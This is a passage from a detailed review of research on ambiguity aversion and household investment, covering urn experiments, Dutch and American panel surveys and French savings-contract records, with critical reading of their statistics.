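The explanation also depends on the correlation between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion, which varies across studies. Bossaerts and colleagues, like Kocher and Trautmann, found that more risk-averse people were more ambiguity-averse. Ahn and colleagues found no correlation, and in the Dutch household survey the correlation was slightly negative.

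These experiments show that, as the theory predicts, some people who are told clearly which odds are unknown pay less for ambiguous assets, hedge against them or refuse to hold them, and that their refusal can affect prices. The experiments cannot show that household choices work the same way. Participants spent an hour or two investing money that the experimenter had provided and that they could not use for anything else. A household may own no shares because it has no savings, dislikes the fees, distrusts brokers or has never considered buying any. Any of these reasons could outweigh an effect that is visible in a laboratory.

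Ahn and colleagues did not test prediction in the sense used here either, because they inferred each subject's attitude from the same portfolios it was meant to explain.

### Losses and unlikely events

The household surveys mostly measure ambiguity aversion with a bet that has an even chance of winning a prize. Buying shares differs because the investor can lose money and some of the most important outcomes, such as a crash, are unlikely. If people treat ambiguity differently in such cases, a score from a fifty-fifty urn may be a poor predictor of their attitude to shares.

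*Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) reports a test of this with more than 500 participants. Each started with €20 and took part in only one of seven versions of the experiment, so that answers to one kind of bet could not influence answers to another. The ambiguous bet used a bag of 100 chips in an unknown mix of either two colours (an even chance) or ten colours (a 10% chance). Participants picked their colour before they knew anything about the task, and they could inspect the bag afterwards.

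Participants first chose between the ambiguous bet and one with matching known odds, then made nine more choices that identified their matching probability. When a bet can only lose money, ambiguity-averse people have a matching probability that is too high, because they accept a larger known chance of losing to avoid the unknown one.

Kocher and colleagues based their predictions mainly on the earlier experiments surveyed in *Ambiguity attitudes*. No experiments existed on bets that could either win or lose, so for those they made the standard assumption that people are averse to ambiguity.

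| Bet | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | Averse | Averse |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | Seeking | Neutral or seeking |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | Seeking | Neutral or seeking |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | Averse | Neutral or seeking |
| Even chance of winning or losing €10 | Averse | Neutral or seeking |
| 10% chance of losing €10, otherwise winning €10 | Averse | Neutral or seeking |
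| 10% chance of winning €10, otherwise losing €10 | Averse | Neutral or seeking |

Participants were ambiguity-averse on average only in Ellsberg's original case, an even chance of a gain. The result was the same whether the experimenters used the single choice or the list of nine. The *European Economic Review* published the study in 2018 under a more cautious title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.

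The last three bets are the most like buying a share, which can bring a gain or a loss. Portfolio models that use ambiguity aversion to explain why people avoid shares usually assume that it applies to all outcomes. If the average person is neutral to ambiguity or even seeks it when a loss is possible, ambiguity aversion is a weaker explanation for why so many households own no shares.

Two features of the experiment limit that conclusion. First, participants who lost €20 lost money they had received minutes earlier, and some may have regarded the loss as a smaller gain. People may react differently to losing their own savings. Second, the results are averages. Even if hardly anyone is averse to ambiguous losses in absolute terms, an urn score could still predict share ownership if the people most averse to the urn also like ambiguous losses least. Each participant saw only one kind of bet,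 so we cannot tell from this experiment whether the people most averse to ambiguity in one kind are also the most averse in another.

### Knowledge and competence

Attitudes to ambiguity also vary with how much people think they know. In the 1991 experiments behind the competence hypothesis, Heath and Tversky asked people knowledge questions and how confident they were in each answer. People then chose between betting on their answer and playing a lottery whose chance of winning equalled their stated confidence. They tended to prefer the lottery when they felt ignorant and their own answer when they felt knowledgeable, even though only the lottery's odds were exact. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about either football or politics preferred betting on their strong subject to a game of chance with matching odds, but preferred the game of chance to betting on their weak subject.

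Heath and Tversky explained this through credit and blame. Experts can take credit for their judgement if they win and blame bad luck if they lose. People who bet on a subject they know nothing about get little credit for winning and may look foolish if they lose. Dimmock and colleagues later used their American survey to test one implication, that urn scores matter most for people who feel they know little about investing.

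Feeling knowledgeable could make people dislike ambiguity less, or it could make them more responsive to differences in likelihood. The choice between an answer and a lottery does not separate these effects. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Learning under ambiguity*, measured each one as people learned about real shares. Their subjects, 64 finance students in Rotterdam, valued options on companies that had just listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Newly listed shares have no price history, so the experimenters could withhold the companies' names, start with no information and then add some.

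Each option paid out if the share price did one of three things on a given day: rose by at least 0.5%, fell by at least 0.5%, or stayed in between. Subjects valued an option on each of these events, and one that paid unless the price fell. Suppose a subject values options that pay €100 as follows, and that the value of money to them rises in proportion to the amount. (Baillon and colleagues measured each subject's valuation of money and corrected for it.)

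| The option pays €100 if the price | Value to the subject |
|---|---|
| Rises | €38 |
| Stays in between | €24 |
| Rises or stays in between | €52 |
| Falls | €38 |

One of the last two options must pay, so together they are worth a certain €100. The subject values them at only €90 in total, and the 10% shortfall measures pessimism. The first two options together pay in exactly the same cases as the third, but the subject values them at €62 in total when they are separate and €52 when they are combined, because an unlikely event gets too much weight when it stands alone. Doubling this €10 difference, which is 10% of €100, and adding the pessimism gives an a-insensitivity of 30%. The beliefs underlying these valuations are a 40% chance of a rise, 20% of staying in between and 40% of a fall.

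Baillon and colleagues expected information to reduce both pessimism and a-insensitivity, based on earlier research that included Heath and Tversky's. It reduced a-insensitivity but did not change pessimism. Subjects moved closer to standard theory but still deviated from it. Their beliefs, once corrected for both traits, were close to the market data.

This result bears on the idea that investors prefer domestic shares because familiarity makes them less ambiguous. In the alpha-maxmin model, a-insensitivity is the width of the range of probabilities that a person considers, and the result fits the view that people who learn about a share consider a narrower range. The discount for ambiguity equals (α − ½) × width, so it would shrink with the range if α stayed the same. In this measure, however, the discount is always half the pessimism, so if pessimism stays the same while the range narrows,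 α must rise and the discount does not shrink.

Suppose information reduces the subject's a-insensitivity from 30% to 20% and leaves pessimism at 10%. The options below again pay €100.

| Believed chance of payment | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | €24 | €21 |
| 50% | €45 | €45 |
| 80% | €66 | €69 |

The subject distinguishes better between likely and unlikely events but still pays €5 too little for the fifty-fifty bet. This suggests that familiarity would make an ambiguity-averse person more willing to bet on an outcome they thought likely, but no more willing to accept a fifty-fifty bet on a share.

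The experiment is small, and price data on an unnamed company may not produce the feeling of expertise that Heath and Tversky studied. The subjects were all finance students, who may have felt competent from the start. Because they compared options with certain cash rather than with gambles at known odds, some of their pessimism may have been the general kind that Ahn and colleagues found, which also applies to gambles with known odds. Learning more about a share would give people little reason to lose that pessimism.

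## Household surveys that used urns

To learn whether people who avoid ambiguous assets in the laboratory also avoid real shares, researchers need an urn score and a list of investments for each person. In two studies published in 2016, researchers obtained both by adding urn questions to internet panels, whose members regularly answer surveys about their finances. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker used a Dutch panel and linked share ownership mainly to a-insensitivity, while Dimmock and colleagues used an American panel and linked share ownership to ambiguity aversion.

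### The Dutch survey

CentERdata, a research institute at Tilburg University, runs the Dutch panel and gives households a computer and internet access if they need them. Respondents took five minutes on average to answer the three urn questions described earlier, which had neutral chances of 10%, 50% and 90% and up to six rounds each. The main analysis covers the 666 people who played for real money and had complete records. About 20% of them owned shares or share funds, not counting pensions.

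To turn the three matching probabilities into scores for the two traits, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker fitted a straight line to each person's answers:

matching probability = *c* + *s* × neutral chance

A-insensitivity is 1 − *s*, and ambiguity aversion is 1 − *s* − 2*c*. Someone neutral towards ambiguity has a slope *s* of 1 and an intercept *c* of 0, so both scores are zero. Suppose a person's matching probabilities are 20%, 40% and 70% for neutral chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. The fitted line rises by 50 points while the neutral chance rises by 80, so *s* is 0.625 and a-insensitivity is 0.375. Ambiguity aversion is twice the amount by which the person's average matching probability falls below 50%, which is about 0.13 here.

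Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker expected a-insensitive people, like ambiguity-averse ones, to be less likely to own shares. A-insensitive people give too much weight to unlikely extremes, both good and bad. This should make shares less attractive to them, because large falls in share prices are more common than equally large rises, and most people mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

The data supported the prediction about a-insensitivity. After controls for financial assets, income, age, education, sex and household make-up, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a-insensitivity were 3.3 percentage points less likely to own shares. Adding controls for risk aversion, trust and financial literacy reduced the gap to 2.8 points. If there were no relation, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is not significant at the usual 5% level. In the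 same regression, €23,000 of extra financial assets was associated with a difference of about the same size, and one standard deviation of financial literacy with a difference of 7.7 points.

Ambiguity aversion showed no clear relation with share ownership. More ambiguity-averse people were estimated to be 1.1 percentage points more likely to own shares, the opposite of the expected effect, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 1.7 points. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker argue that the sample was large enough, because the estimate for a-insensitivity had nearly the same standard error and was statistically significant. That shows only that the sample could detect an effect of about 3 points. The plausible range for the effect of ambiguity aversion is about −2 to +4 points, and if the true effect were a 2-point drop in share ownership, a sample of this size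 would detect it only about one time in four.

The aversion score also combines three questions whose relationships with share ownership differ in direction and largely cancel out. When Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker entered the questions separately, people who were more averse to the unlikely bet were 3.9 percentage points more likely to own shares. Those more averse to the fifty-fifty bet were 1.5 points less likely to own shares, and those more averse to the likely bet were 1.8 points less likely, though neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

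### People unsure about share returns

Ambiguity aversion did predict who did not own shares in one part of the Dutch sample. The survey asked whether shares, bonds or savings accounts normally bring the highest return over a long period, and 24.5% of respondents answered "don't know". Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker took this answer as a sign that people felt incompetent about investing and saw share returns as highly ambiguous. In this group, one standard deviation more ambiguity aversion went with share ownership roughly 8 percentage points lower. The estimate for the rest of the sample was 2.5 points higher, a difference of 10.3 points between the groups.

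People who answered the same question incorrectly showed no such pattern. This fits the competence hypothesis from the previous section, which concerns how much people think they know rather than how much they actually know.

However, the summary statistics imply that only about 13 of the roughly 163 people who answered "don't know" owned shares. An estimate that depends on those 13 could change considerably if a few of them had scored differently on the urn questions.

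The survey also included two consistency checks, in which respondents chose again after the known chance was raised or lowered by 20% from their matching probability. On the first check 19.7% contradicted their earlier answers, and on the second 34.1% did, partly because a programming error made some of these questions too similar to the original choice. Among the 330 respondents who passed both checks, the difference between the unsure and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 1.6, with a standard error of about 9 points. This group was too small to confirm or refute the original finding. The drop associated with a-insensitivity grew to 5.4 points in this group, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

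Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker suggest that ambiguity aversion had a weak effect because shares can bring losses as well as gains. Many people who avoid ambiguity about gains seek it about losses, and these tendencies would partly offset each other when someone considers buying shares. A-insensitivity distorts the odds of gains and losses in the same way, so its effects would not cancel out. The experiment by Kocher and colleagues supports the first part of this explanation, since its participants were on average averse to ambiguity only when they had an even chance of a gain. The Dutch survey did not measure attitudes to losses, so it could not test the explanation directly.

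### The American survey

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran the American panel and, like CentERdata, equipped households that lacked internet access. The panel received the urn questions in March and April 2012. Of the 3,258 respondents, Dimmock and colleagues dropped 188 who had spent less than two minutes on the ambiguity questions, 30 who had not finished them and 97 whose background information was incomplete. This left 2,943 people, whose answers they weighted to represent the American population. Information about shareholdings came from other surveys of the same panel between 2008 and 2014.

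Their main score uses only the fifty-fifty bet for $15. As mentioned earlier, one standard deviation more aversion goes with a 2-point drop in share ownership, from a base of 23%. That estimate comes from a regression with about twenty controls, and the table compares it with the estimates for some of the other characteristics.

| Characteristic | Change in the chance of owning shares, per standard deviation |
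|---|---|
| Financial literacy | +6.8 points |
| Family income | +5.3 points |
| Wealth | +5.0 points |
| Self-reported health | +2.4 points |
| Ambiguity aversion | −2.0 points |
| Risk aversion | +1.9 points |
| Distrust of other people | −0.4 points (not significant) |

Ambiguity aversion therefore matters about as much as health and less than a third as much as financial literacy, which the survey measured with three quiz questions. Dimmock and colleagues point out that a $238,000 difference in wealth would produce the same change in ownership. Given the published significance level, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 4 points.

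Using only each person's first choice between the two boxes gives a similar result. People who chose the known box were 3.9 percentage points less likely to own shares than everyone else.

Many households have almost nothing to invest, and even a small fee could keep them out of the market regardless of their attitude to ambiguity. Dimmock and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the 1,881 respondents with at least $500 in financial assets, of whom 37.3% owned shares. In this group, share ownership was 3.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional ambiguity aversion, nearly twice the full-sample figure. An additional explanation is most useful for this group, because it is hard to explain why people with savings stay out of the market.

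The 731 shareholders held an average of 51.4% of their financial assets in shares. Those who were one standard deviation more ambiguity averse held a share allocation 4.0 percentage points lower, though this result was significant only at the 10% level.

### Which shares people owned, and who sold in the crisis

The American panel had also asked its members about particular kinds of shares. Different members answered different surveys, so the samples for these questions are much smaller. Dimmock and colleagues found no sign that ambiguity aversion affected who took part in which survey. Unless marked otherwise in the table, the results are significant at the 5% level or better.

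| Outcome | Sample | Number of people | Average | Change per standard deviation of aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns foreign shares | Everyone asked | 779 | 13.3% | −2.6 points |
| Owns foreign shares | Shareholders | 258 | 27.0% | −8.0 points |
| Owns the employer's shares | Employees | 664 | 5.0% | +1.4 points (10% level) |
| Owns the employer's shares | Employees who own shares | 155 | – | +11.7 points |
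| Owns individual shares | Shareholders | 701 | 68.5% | −8.7 points |
| Fraction of share investments in individual companies | Shareholders | 319 | 42.2% | −11.5 points |
| Sold more shares than they bought in the crisis | People who owned shares before it | 524 | 6.7% | +4.5 points |

The results for foreign and employers' shares are in the directions that theory predicts. The pattern also holds among shareholders alone, so it is not explained only by ambiguity-averse people staying out of the market.

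Some of these results depend on very few people. An ownership rate of 5% among 664 employees is about 33 people, and a rate of 6.7% among 524 investors is about 35 sellers. Weighting makes these counts approximate, but a few unusual respondents could shift either result.

The data on foreign shares are also inconsistent. If 13.3% of the 779 people owned foreign shares and all of them were among the 258 shareholders, about 40% of the shareholders should have owned foreign shares, but the reported figure is 27%. Weighting complicates the comparison, but some people probably reported foreign shares in one survey and no shares in another. Such errors make a real relation harder to detect.

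The results for individual shares are the most complicated, because the predicted direction depends on whether people find the overall market or a few familiar companies more ambiguous. Dimmock and colleagues separated these cases using people's ratings of their own knowledge of the stock market. Among shareholders who rated their knowledge as very low, one standard deviation more aversion was associated with a 45.9-point increase in the fraction of their share investments held in individual companies. Among the other shareholders, it was associated with a 13.4-point decrease. When the researchers grouped people by financial quiz score instead, the corresponding figures were +10.5 and −17.1 points.

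An increase of 45.9 points is larger than the average fraction, and it comes from a small group. People who rated their knowledge higher were 18.5 points more likely to own shares, so few of the 319 shareholders in this analysis can have rated their knowledge very low. The published standard errors also look too small. The fraction has a standard deviation of 44 points, so a simple comparison among 319 people would have a standard error of about 2.5 points (44 divided by the square root of 319), but the published figure for the whole group is about 1 point.

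This reversal does not appear in the data on whether people owned any individual shares. Ambiguity-averse people with little knowledge of the market were neither more nor less likely to own them. Dimmock and colleagues explain that investors tend either to hold a few individual shares alongside their funds or to put everything into a few companies, and a yes-or-no question does not distinguish these two groups. In their sample, the typical owner of individual shares held shares in two companies.

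The crisis results cover sales between October 2008 and May 2009. One standard deviation more ambiguity aversion raised the predicted chance of being a net seller from 6.7% to about 11%, the largest proportional change in the full-sample results. Unlike the other comparisons, which cover only what people owned at one moment, this one covers how they reacted to an event.

### Did respondents answer consistently?

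Urn scores are noisy, so Dimmock and colleagues asked each person two check questions. If a person's matching probability was 40%, the first check offered a known chance of 50%, which they should have preferred to the unknown box. The second offered a known chance of 30%, which they should have turned down. About 30.4% of respondents answered the first check inconsistently and 14.0% the second, which is similar to the rates in laboratory studies.

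Error in the scores should weaken any relation with real behaviour, so the relation should be stronger among people who answered consistently. Dimmock and colleagues report that it was, but their estimates support this only for some ways of measuring ambiguity aversion, as the table shows.

| Sample | Number of people | Drop in ownership per standard deviation of aversion | Drop for people whose first choice was averse |
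|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,943 | 2.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Consistent answers only | 1,746 | 2.5 points (10% level) | 3.1 points (not significant) |
| At least $500 in financial assets | 1,881 | 3.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Both conditions | 1,199 | 4.7 points | 5.8 points (10% level) |

Dropping inconsistent respondents increased the estimated effect by a quarter with the full score but reduced it by about a fifth with the simple first choice. These differences are small compared with the sampling error, so the check questions provide little evidence about whether response error hides a stronger relation. The estimated effects are larger on both measures for people with some savings.

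The order of the questions also affected the scores. The survey randomly chose whether the risk or ambiguity questions came first. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013), the first draft of the American study, reported that people who answered the risk questions first scored 6.7 points higher on ambiguity aversion. This is almost a third of a standard deviation, and several times the average score of 1.8 points. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that thinking about known odds made the unknown odds look worse by comparison. The regressions control for the order, but the effect shows that a person's score depends partly on which questions they have just answered.

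### Does feeling competent matter?

Dimmock and colleagues tested the competence hypothesis in the American survey. Among people who rated their own knowledge very low, each standard deviation of ambiguity aversion was associated with a 4.6 percentage point drop in stock market participation. Among the rest, the drop was an insignificant 1.2 points. When they measured knowledge with a financial quiz instead, the drops were 3.3 and 0.9 points.

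The difference between the groups was not itself significant. Chance can produce a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in another even if the true effect is the same in both, and Dimmock and colleagues say that they cannot conclude that the effects differ. In their conclusion, however, they describe the relation as stronger for people with less knowledge, and suggest that financial education could reduce the effect of ambiguity aversion. The Dutch survey found a significant difference between its groups, but the key group had about 13 shareholders. The differences in the two surveys are in the same direction, but they do not settle whether the effect varies between groups.

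If the pattern is real, it limits how much ambiguity aversion matters for the market as a whole. People who answered all the quiz questions correctly made up about half the American sample and owned about 90% of its financial wealth, and their urn scores had no significant relation with share ownership. When Dimmock and colleagues put their estimates into a model of share prices, ambiguity attitudes raised the expected extra return on shares by only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year, or by 1.2 points when they used only consistent respondents.

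### Testing many outcomes

Dimmock and colleagues related the urn scores to seven outcomes. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely at least one will look significant by chance. A common and strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each outcome here would need a p-value below about 0.7%.

The published significance levels imply that four of the seven results fail this standard: owning any shares, the fraction of assets in shares, owning foreign shares and owning the employer's shares. The two results for individual shares and the one for crisis sales would pass, but they are not the safest evidence for the theory, because it could explain a relationship in either direction for individual shares and only about 35 people sold in the crisis.

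The correction is arguably too strict for this study. Earlier theoretical papers had predicted the direction of most of the results, and the results matched each prediction. Luck is less likely to produce a whole set of results in the predicted directions than a single significant one. However, the outcomes overlap, since someone who owns no shares cannot own foreign ones, so the seven results are not independent confirmations.

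### Reverse causality

Investing is less likely to shape people's answers to questions about urns than to questions about shares, but it still could. For example, someone who has done well in the stock market might become more comfortable with unknown odds in general.

The problem is more serious for crisis sales, which happened about three years before the urn questions. Dimmock and colleagues reply that investment choices in the crisis were unlikely to affect people's feelings about urns so much later. This is plausible, but the data cannot confirm it. Someone who sold at a large loss in early 2009 might have become warier of every kind of uncertainty, which would produce the same correlation. Urn scores collected before a crisis would avoid the problem.

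Dimmock and colleagues acknowledge that self-rated knowledge has a similar weakness, because people who own shares may learn about the market from owning them. They argue that this mainly distorts the estimated effect of knowledge, not the comparison of ambiguity aversion between people with more and less knowledge.

### Trust, literacy and risk aversion

Another possibility is that a third trait affects both urn answers and investments. Some candidates are less plausible than others because the trait must be correlated with both.

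To rule out distrust, Dimmock and colleagues controlled for a standard survey question on whether most people can be trusted, and the result for ambiguity aversion remained. They add that RAND regularly paid panel members, so respondents had little reason to doubt the prizes. In the first draft, the correlation between distrust and the score on the fifty-fifty bet was only 0.01, so distrust could hardly have produced the result. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker also argue that a distrustful person should undervalue every unknown bet, but their Dutch respondents on average overvalued the unlikely one.

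Poor understanding of money or probability is also an unlikely explanation. In the American survey, people with a college education or better quiz scores were slightly more ambiguity-averse. Both groups are generally more likely to own shares, so any knowledge the controls missed would have hidden part of the negative relation instead of creating it. Adding a measure of cognitive ability, available for part of the sample, did not change the results. The Dutch results were similar when Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker kept only the 347 respondents with tertiary education.

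Optimism is harder to measure. The surveys showed whether some Americans overestimated their chance of living past 75, and controlling for this made no difference. In the Dutch panel, 347 people had answered questions about their economic expectations, and none of their answers was significantly correlated with either ambiguity score.

Risk aversion is the most difficult case because it should in theory reduce investment in shares, and in the first American draft it had a correlation of 0.17 with the score on the fifty-fifty bet. If the survey measured it badly, ambiguity aversion could pick up some of its effect. There is some reason for concern, because more risk-averse people were 1.9 points more likely to own shares in the regression. Dimmock and colleagues traced this to a small group of respondents whose answers showed extreme risk seeking. Without them, the relation was negative but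 insignificant. The positive relation also disappeared among people with at least $500. Other household surveys often find no relation between measured risk aversion and share ownership, which suggests that the usual questions capture little of what matters for investing.

Dimmock and colleagues' best reply relies on shares in foreign companies and in people's own employers, where risk aversion and ambiguity aversion predict opposite choices. Shareholders with high urn scores tended to choose as ambiguity aversion predicts. A rival explanation would therefore have to explain why people avoid most shares but favour their employer's. Risk aversion and distrust do not obviously explain this. A general liking for familiar things might, but it would be hard to distinguish from ambiguity aversion. The argument's strength depends on the results for employers' shares, which come from about 33 owners.

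### What changed between the drafts

The American study went through at least two drafts before publication. In the 2013 draft, Dimmock and colleagues combined all three urn questions into one aversion score, giving the fifty-fifty bet twice the weight of each of the others. An increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with share ownership 1.6 percentage points lower, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The introduction gave the difference as 15% of the base rate, but the full-sample estimate was 6.9% of that rate. A figure close to 15% appears only among consistent respondents with at least $500. The draft also covered retirement planning and two kinds of insurance, but not foreign shares, employers' shares, individual shares or crisis sales.

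*Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013), in the June 2014 revision of the same working paper, used only the fifty-fifty bet and replaced retirement planning and insurance with the new outcomes. The drop in ownership was now 2.0 points and significant at the 5% level. Using a single question is easier to justify from the financial models, which do not include a-insensitivity, but it also helped the main result reach the usual significance threshold. With the change in outcomes, the team had examined at least ten in total, three more than the published paper covers.

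Between the 2014 version and the published paper, no finding changed direction, but several became larger.

| Change per standard deviation of aversion | June 2014 | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Owning shares, everyone | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Owning shares, people with at least $500 | −3.3 points | −3.7 points |
| Fraction of assets in shares, shareholders | −3.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Owning foreign shares, shareholders | −6.9 points | −8.0 points |
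| Owning the employer's shares, shareholders | +10.0 points | +11.7 points |
| Fraction in individual companies, low self-rated knowledge | +38.9 points | +45.9 points |
| Selling in the crisis | +4.1 points | +4.5 points |

The estimates probably grew between the 2014 version and the published one mostly because the units changed. In the 2014 version, the coefficient for the fraction of assets in shares was 0.193 per unit of aversion (100 points on the score). Multiplying this by the full-sample standard deviation of 0.21 gives the published 4.0 percentage points. The 2014 figure of 3.6 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the earlier calculation seems to have used only shareholders' scores, which vary less than the full sample's. The smaller 2014 figures are therefore the better guide to how much behaviour differs between typical shareholders.

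The Dutch results seem to have been more stable. In their 2013 draft, Dimmock and colleagues describe a 2012 version of the Dutch paper with the same two findings as the published one. Both versions report a link with a-insensitivity, and a link with aversion only among people who saw share returns as highly ambiguous.

### Comparing the two surveys

The two surveys' findings on ambiguity aversion conflict less than their headline results suggest. For the fifty-fifty bet, the only bet in the main American score, the Dutch estimate was a drop of 1.5 points, close to the American 2.0. The American sample was more than four times as large, enough to distinguish a drop of that size from zero. Dimmock and colleagues also argue that the Dutch scores came from a different model of ambiguity from the ones financial economists use, and that the Dutch tests therefore do not correspond to the theory's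 predictions.

In an earlier Dutch study of trust and share ownership, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008) included a measure of ambiguity aversion as a control and found no significant relation. This is a weak test because, as Dimmock and colleagues point out in the 2013 draft, the measure came from a hypothetical bet whose probabilities were known.

The two surveys conflict more seriously over a-insensitivity. The 2013 American draft measured it with a score that ranks people exactly as the Dutch score does. On the same scale, the average was about 40% in the United States and 41% in the Netherlands. People who were one standard deviation more a-insensitive were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to own shares in the United States, though this difference was not significant, and 2.8 points less likely in the Netherlands. The gap between the two estimates is more than twice its standard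 error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The published American paper does not report the result among its main findings.

Dimmock and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the two countries' experience of crashes. The Amsterdam exchange fell by 21% in 2001, 36% in 2002 and 52% in the worst year of the financial crisis, compared with 13%, 23% and 38% for the American S&P 500. People who exaggerate unlikely disasters might react more strongly where disasters have been worse. The researchers offered this explanation after seeing the results, and two countries are too few to test it. Until other surveys find the same relation, the evidence linking a-insensitivity to share ownership comes from 666 Dutch respondents, and the estimate falls just short of significance once the controls include risk aversion, trust and financial literacy.

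## Investors' account records

The American survey relied on what people said they owned, and its figures for foreign shares did not add up. A financial company's records show what each client held every month, without relying on the client's memory. Researchers can also use them to calculate each client's returns, how much they fluctuated and which markets they followed. Few people could report these accurately in a survey. But the records contain nothing about attitudes, so researchers still have to question the clients. The records also cover only the money that clients keep with that company.

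Bianchi and Tallon were, to their knowledge, the first to relate people's ambiguity aversion to such records.

### The French clients

The records came from a large French financial institution and cover *assurance vie*, a savings contract that 41% of French households held in 2010. Clients divide their money between two kinds of fund. Euro funds hold mostly bonds, and the company guarantees the capital. The riskier funds hold mostly shares. Clients know roughly how much risk each fund is meant to carry and whether it invests in domestic, emerging or world markets, but neither they nor the researchers can see exactly what it contains. Clients can move money between funds at any time.

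The institution gave a survey company a list of about 30,000 clients who had a contract at the end of 2010. The company questioned 511 of them, using quotas to match French households in family status, employment and income. The monthly records run from September 2002 to April 2011, although some clients appear for only 11 months. On average, a client's portfolio was worth €32,700 and made up about 10% of their total wealth.

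Two hypothetical questions measured ambiguity aversion. Clients first chose between a known 50% chance of winning €1,000 and an unknown chance of winning the same amount. The second question lowered the known chance to 40% for clients who had chosen it and raised it to 60% for those who had chosen the unknown chance. Their answers gave an index from 1 to 4.

| Index | First choice | Second choice | Implied matching probability |
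|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unknown chance | Unknown chance over 60% | Above 60% |
| 2 | Unknown chance | 60% | 50% to 60% |
| 3 | 50% | Unknown chance over 40% | 40% to 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | Below 40% |

The average was 3.1, so most clients were ambiguity-averse. The index is coarse at that end of the scale, because a client with a matching probability of 39% gets the same score as one with 5%. The lack of real prizes is another weakness, because hypothetical answers in the Dutch survey predicted people's economic decisions poorly.

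The French clients' answers seem to contain some information, since clients with a higher index were also more likely to say that they minded uncertainty. These clients tended to be younger and to have higher incomes, but the index was not significantly related to confidence about financial risk, impatience or the ability to calculate interest.

### What the clients held

In these records, more ambiguity-averse clients were no less likely to hold riskier funds and did not put a smaller fraction of their money into them, contrary to the theory's two most basic predictions. They differed from other clients in which riskier funds they chose.

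| Feature of the portfolio | Average | Change per step on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction in riskier funds | 23.1% | +0.7 points (not significant) |
| Volatility (standard deviation of monthly returns) | 0.48% | +0.043 points |
| Exposure to the French market | 0.097 | +0.010 |
| Exposure to the world market | 0.074 | +0.001 (not significant) |
| French minus world exposure | 0.023 | +0.007 |
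| Variation in returns that market factors explain | 20.4% | −1.3 points |
| Monthly return | 0.385% | +0.012 points |

All estimates control for risk aversion, age, sex, education, marital status, income and wealth. They are significant at the 5% level or better unless otherwise noted.

Exposure here means a portfolio's beta, which is how much its return tends to move when a market index moves by 1%. The average portfolio has a French beta of 0.097, so it tends to lose about 1% when the CAC 40, the main index of large French companies, falls by 10%. Each step up the ambiguity index adds about 0.1 percentage points to that loss. Bianchi and Tallon measured exposure to the world market with the MSCI World index and found almost no difference between more and less ambiguity-averse clients.

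Home bias here is the French beta minus the world beta. The estimate of 0.007 also controls for the sum of the two betas, so it does not simply reflect some clients holding more shares of every kind. It agrees in direction with the survey by Dimmock and colleagues, in which ambiguity-averse Americans were less likely to own foreign shares. However, the measure is imprecise because share prices in different countries tend to rise and fall together, so a fund that holds only French shares will also have a high world beta.

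Bianchi and Tallon measured diversification by calculating how much of the variation in each client's returns five standard market factors could explain. The factors explained less for more ambiguity-averse clients, which suggests that these clients took more risk that diversification could have removed. Some of the unexplained variation probably comes from the euro funds, since factors based on share prices explain little of the variation in bond returns.

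These are differences between very cautious portfolios. Their average monthly volatility was 0.48%, less than a tenth of the CAC 40's 5.4%. Moving from the bottom of the ambiguity index to the top adds about 0.13 percentage points, so the most ambiguity-averse clients took more risk only in comparison with other holders of a contract in which 77% of the money was in guaranteed funds.

Without controls, the index explained only 0.6% of the variation in volatility and 0.8% of the variation in French exposure. Bianchi and Tallon suggest that financial advisers should take ambiguity aversion into account, since European rules already require them to ask about clients' preferences. On these figures, however, two questions of this type would help an adviser very little in predicting which portfolio a client will choose.

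Ambiguity aversion had no clear relation with the fraction held in riskier funds. One standard deviation more aversion went with a fraction 0.8 points higher, with a plausible range of about −1.7 to +3.2 points. That range excludes a drop as large as the 4 points in the American survey. But the American figure covers all of a household's financial assets, while the French one covers a single contract, and clients may take most of their risk elsewhere. Risk aversion had no clear relation with the fraction either (0.6 points lower per step, with a standard error of 1.1), so this may not be the decision in which ambiguity aversion would show.

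Bianchi and Tallon found no systematic difference in the other results between clients who kept more of their wealth in the contract and those who kept less.

### Higher returns

Each step up the ambiguity-aversion index was associated with returns about 0.012 percentage points a month higher, or about 0.14 points a year (€47 on the average portfolio). Although the difference is small, the more ambiguity-averse clients did not earn less than others. Economists who study markets over long periods often assume that such investors do earn less, so that their wealth shrinks until they no longer affect prices.

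They did gain more in good months and lose more in bad ones. The estimates imply that when the average portfolio gained 1% in a month, each step on the index added about 0.10 points, and when it lost 0.5%, each step subtracted about 0.11 points. Over the whole period, the good months outweighed the bad.

The source of the extra return is unclear. Home bias would have reduced it, because French shares returned about 0.5% a month in these years, compared with 0.7% for world shares. More averse clients were also more exposed to companies that invest little, which Bianchi and Tallon suggest seem less ambiguous than fast-growing ones. After they adjusted for exposure to the market factors, the extra return was about 0.010 points a month, and in half of the versions of this analysis it was no longer significant even at the 10% level. With less than nine years of data, luck remains a reasonable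 explanation.

### Keeping the riskier share steady

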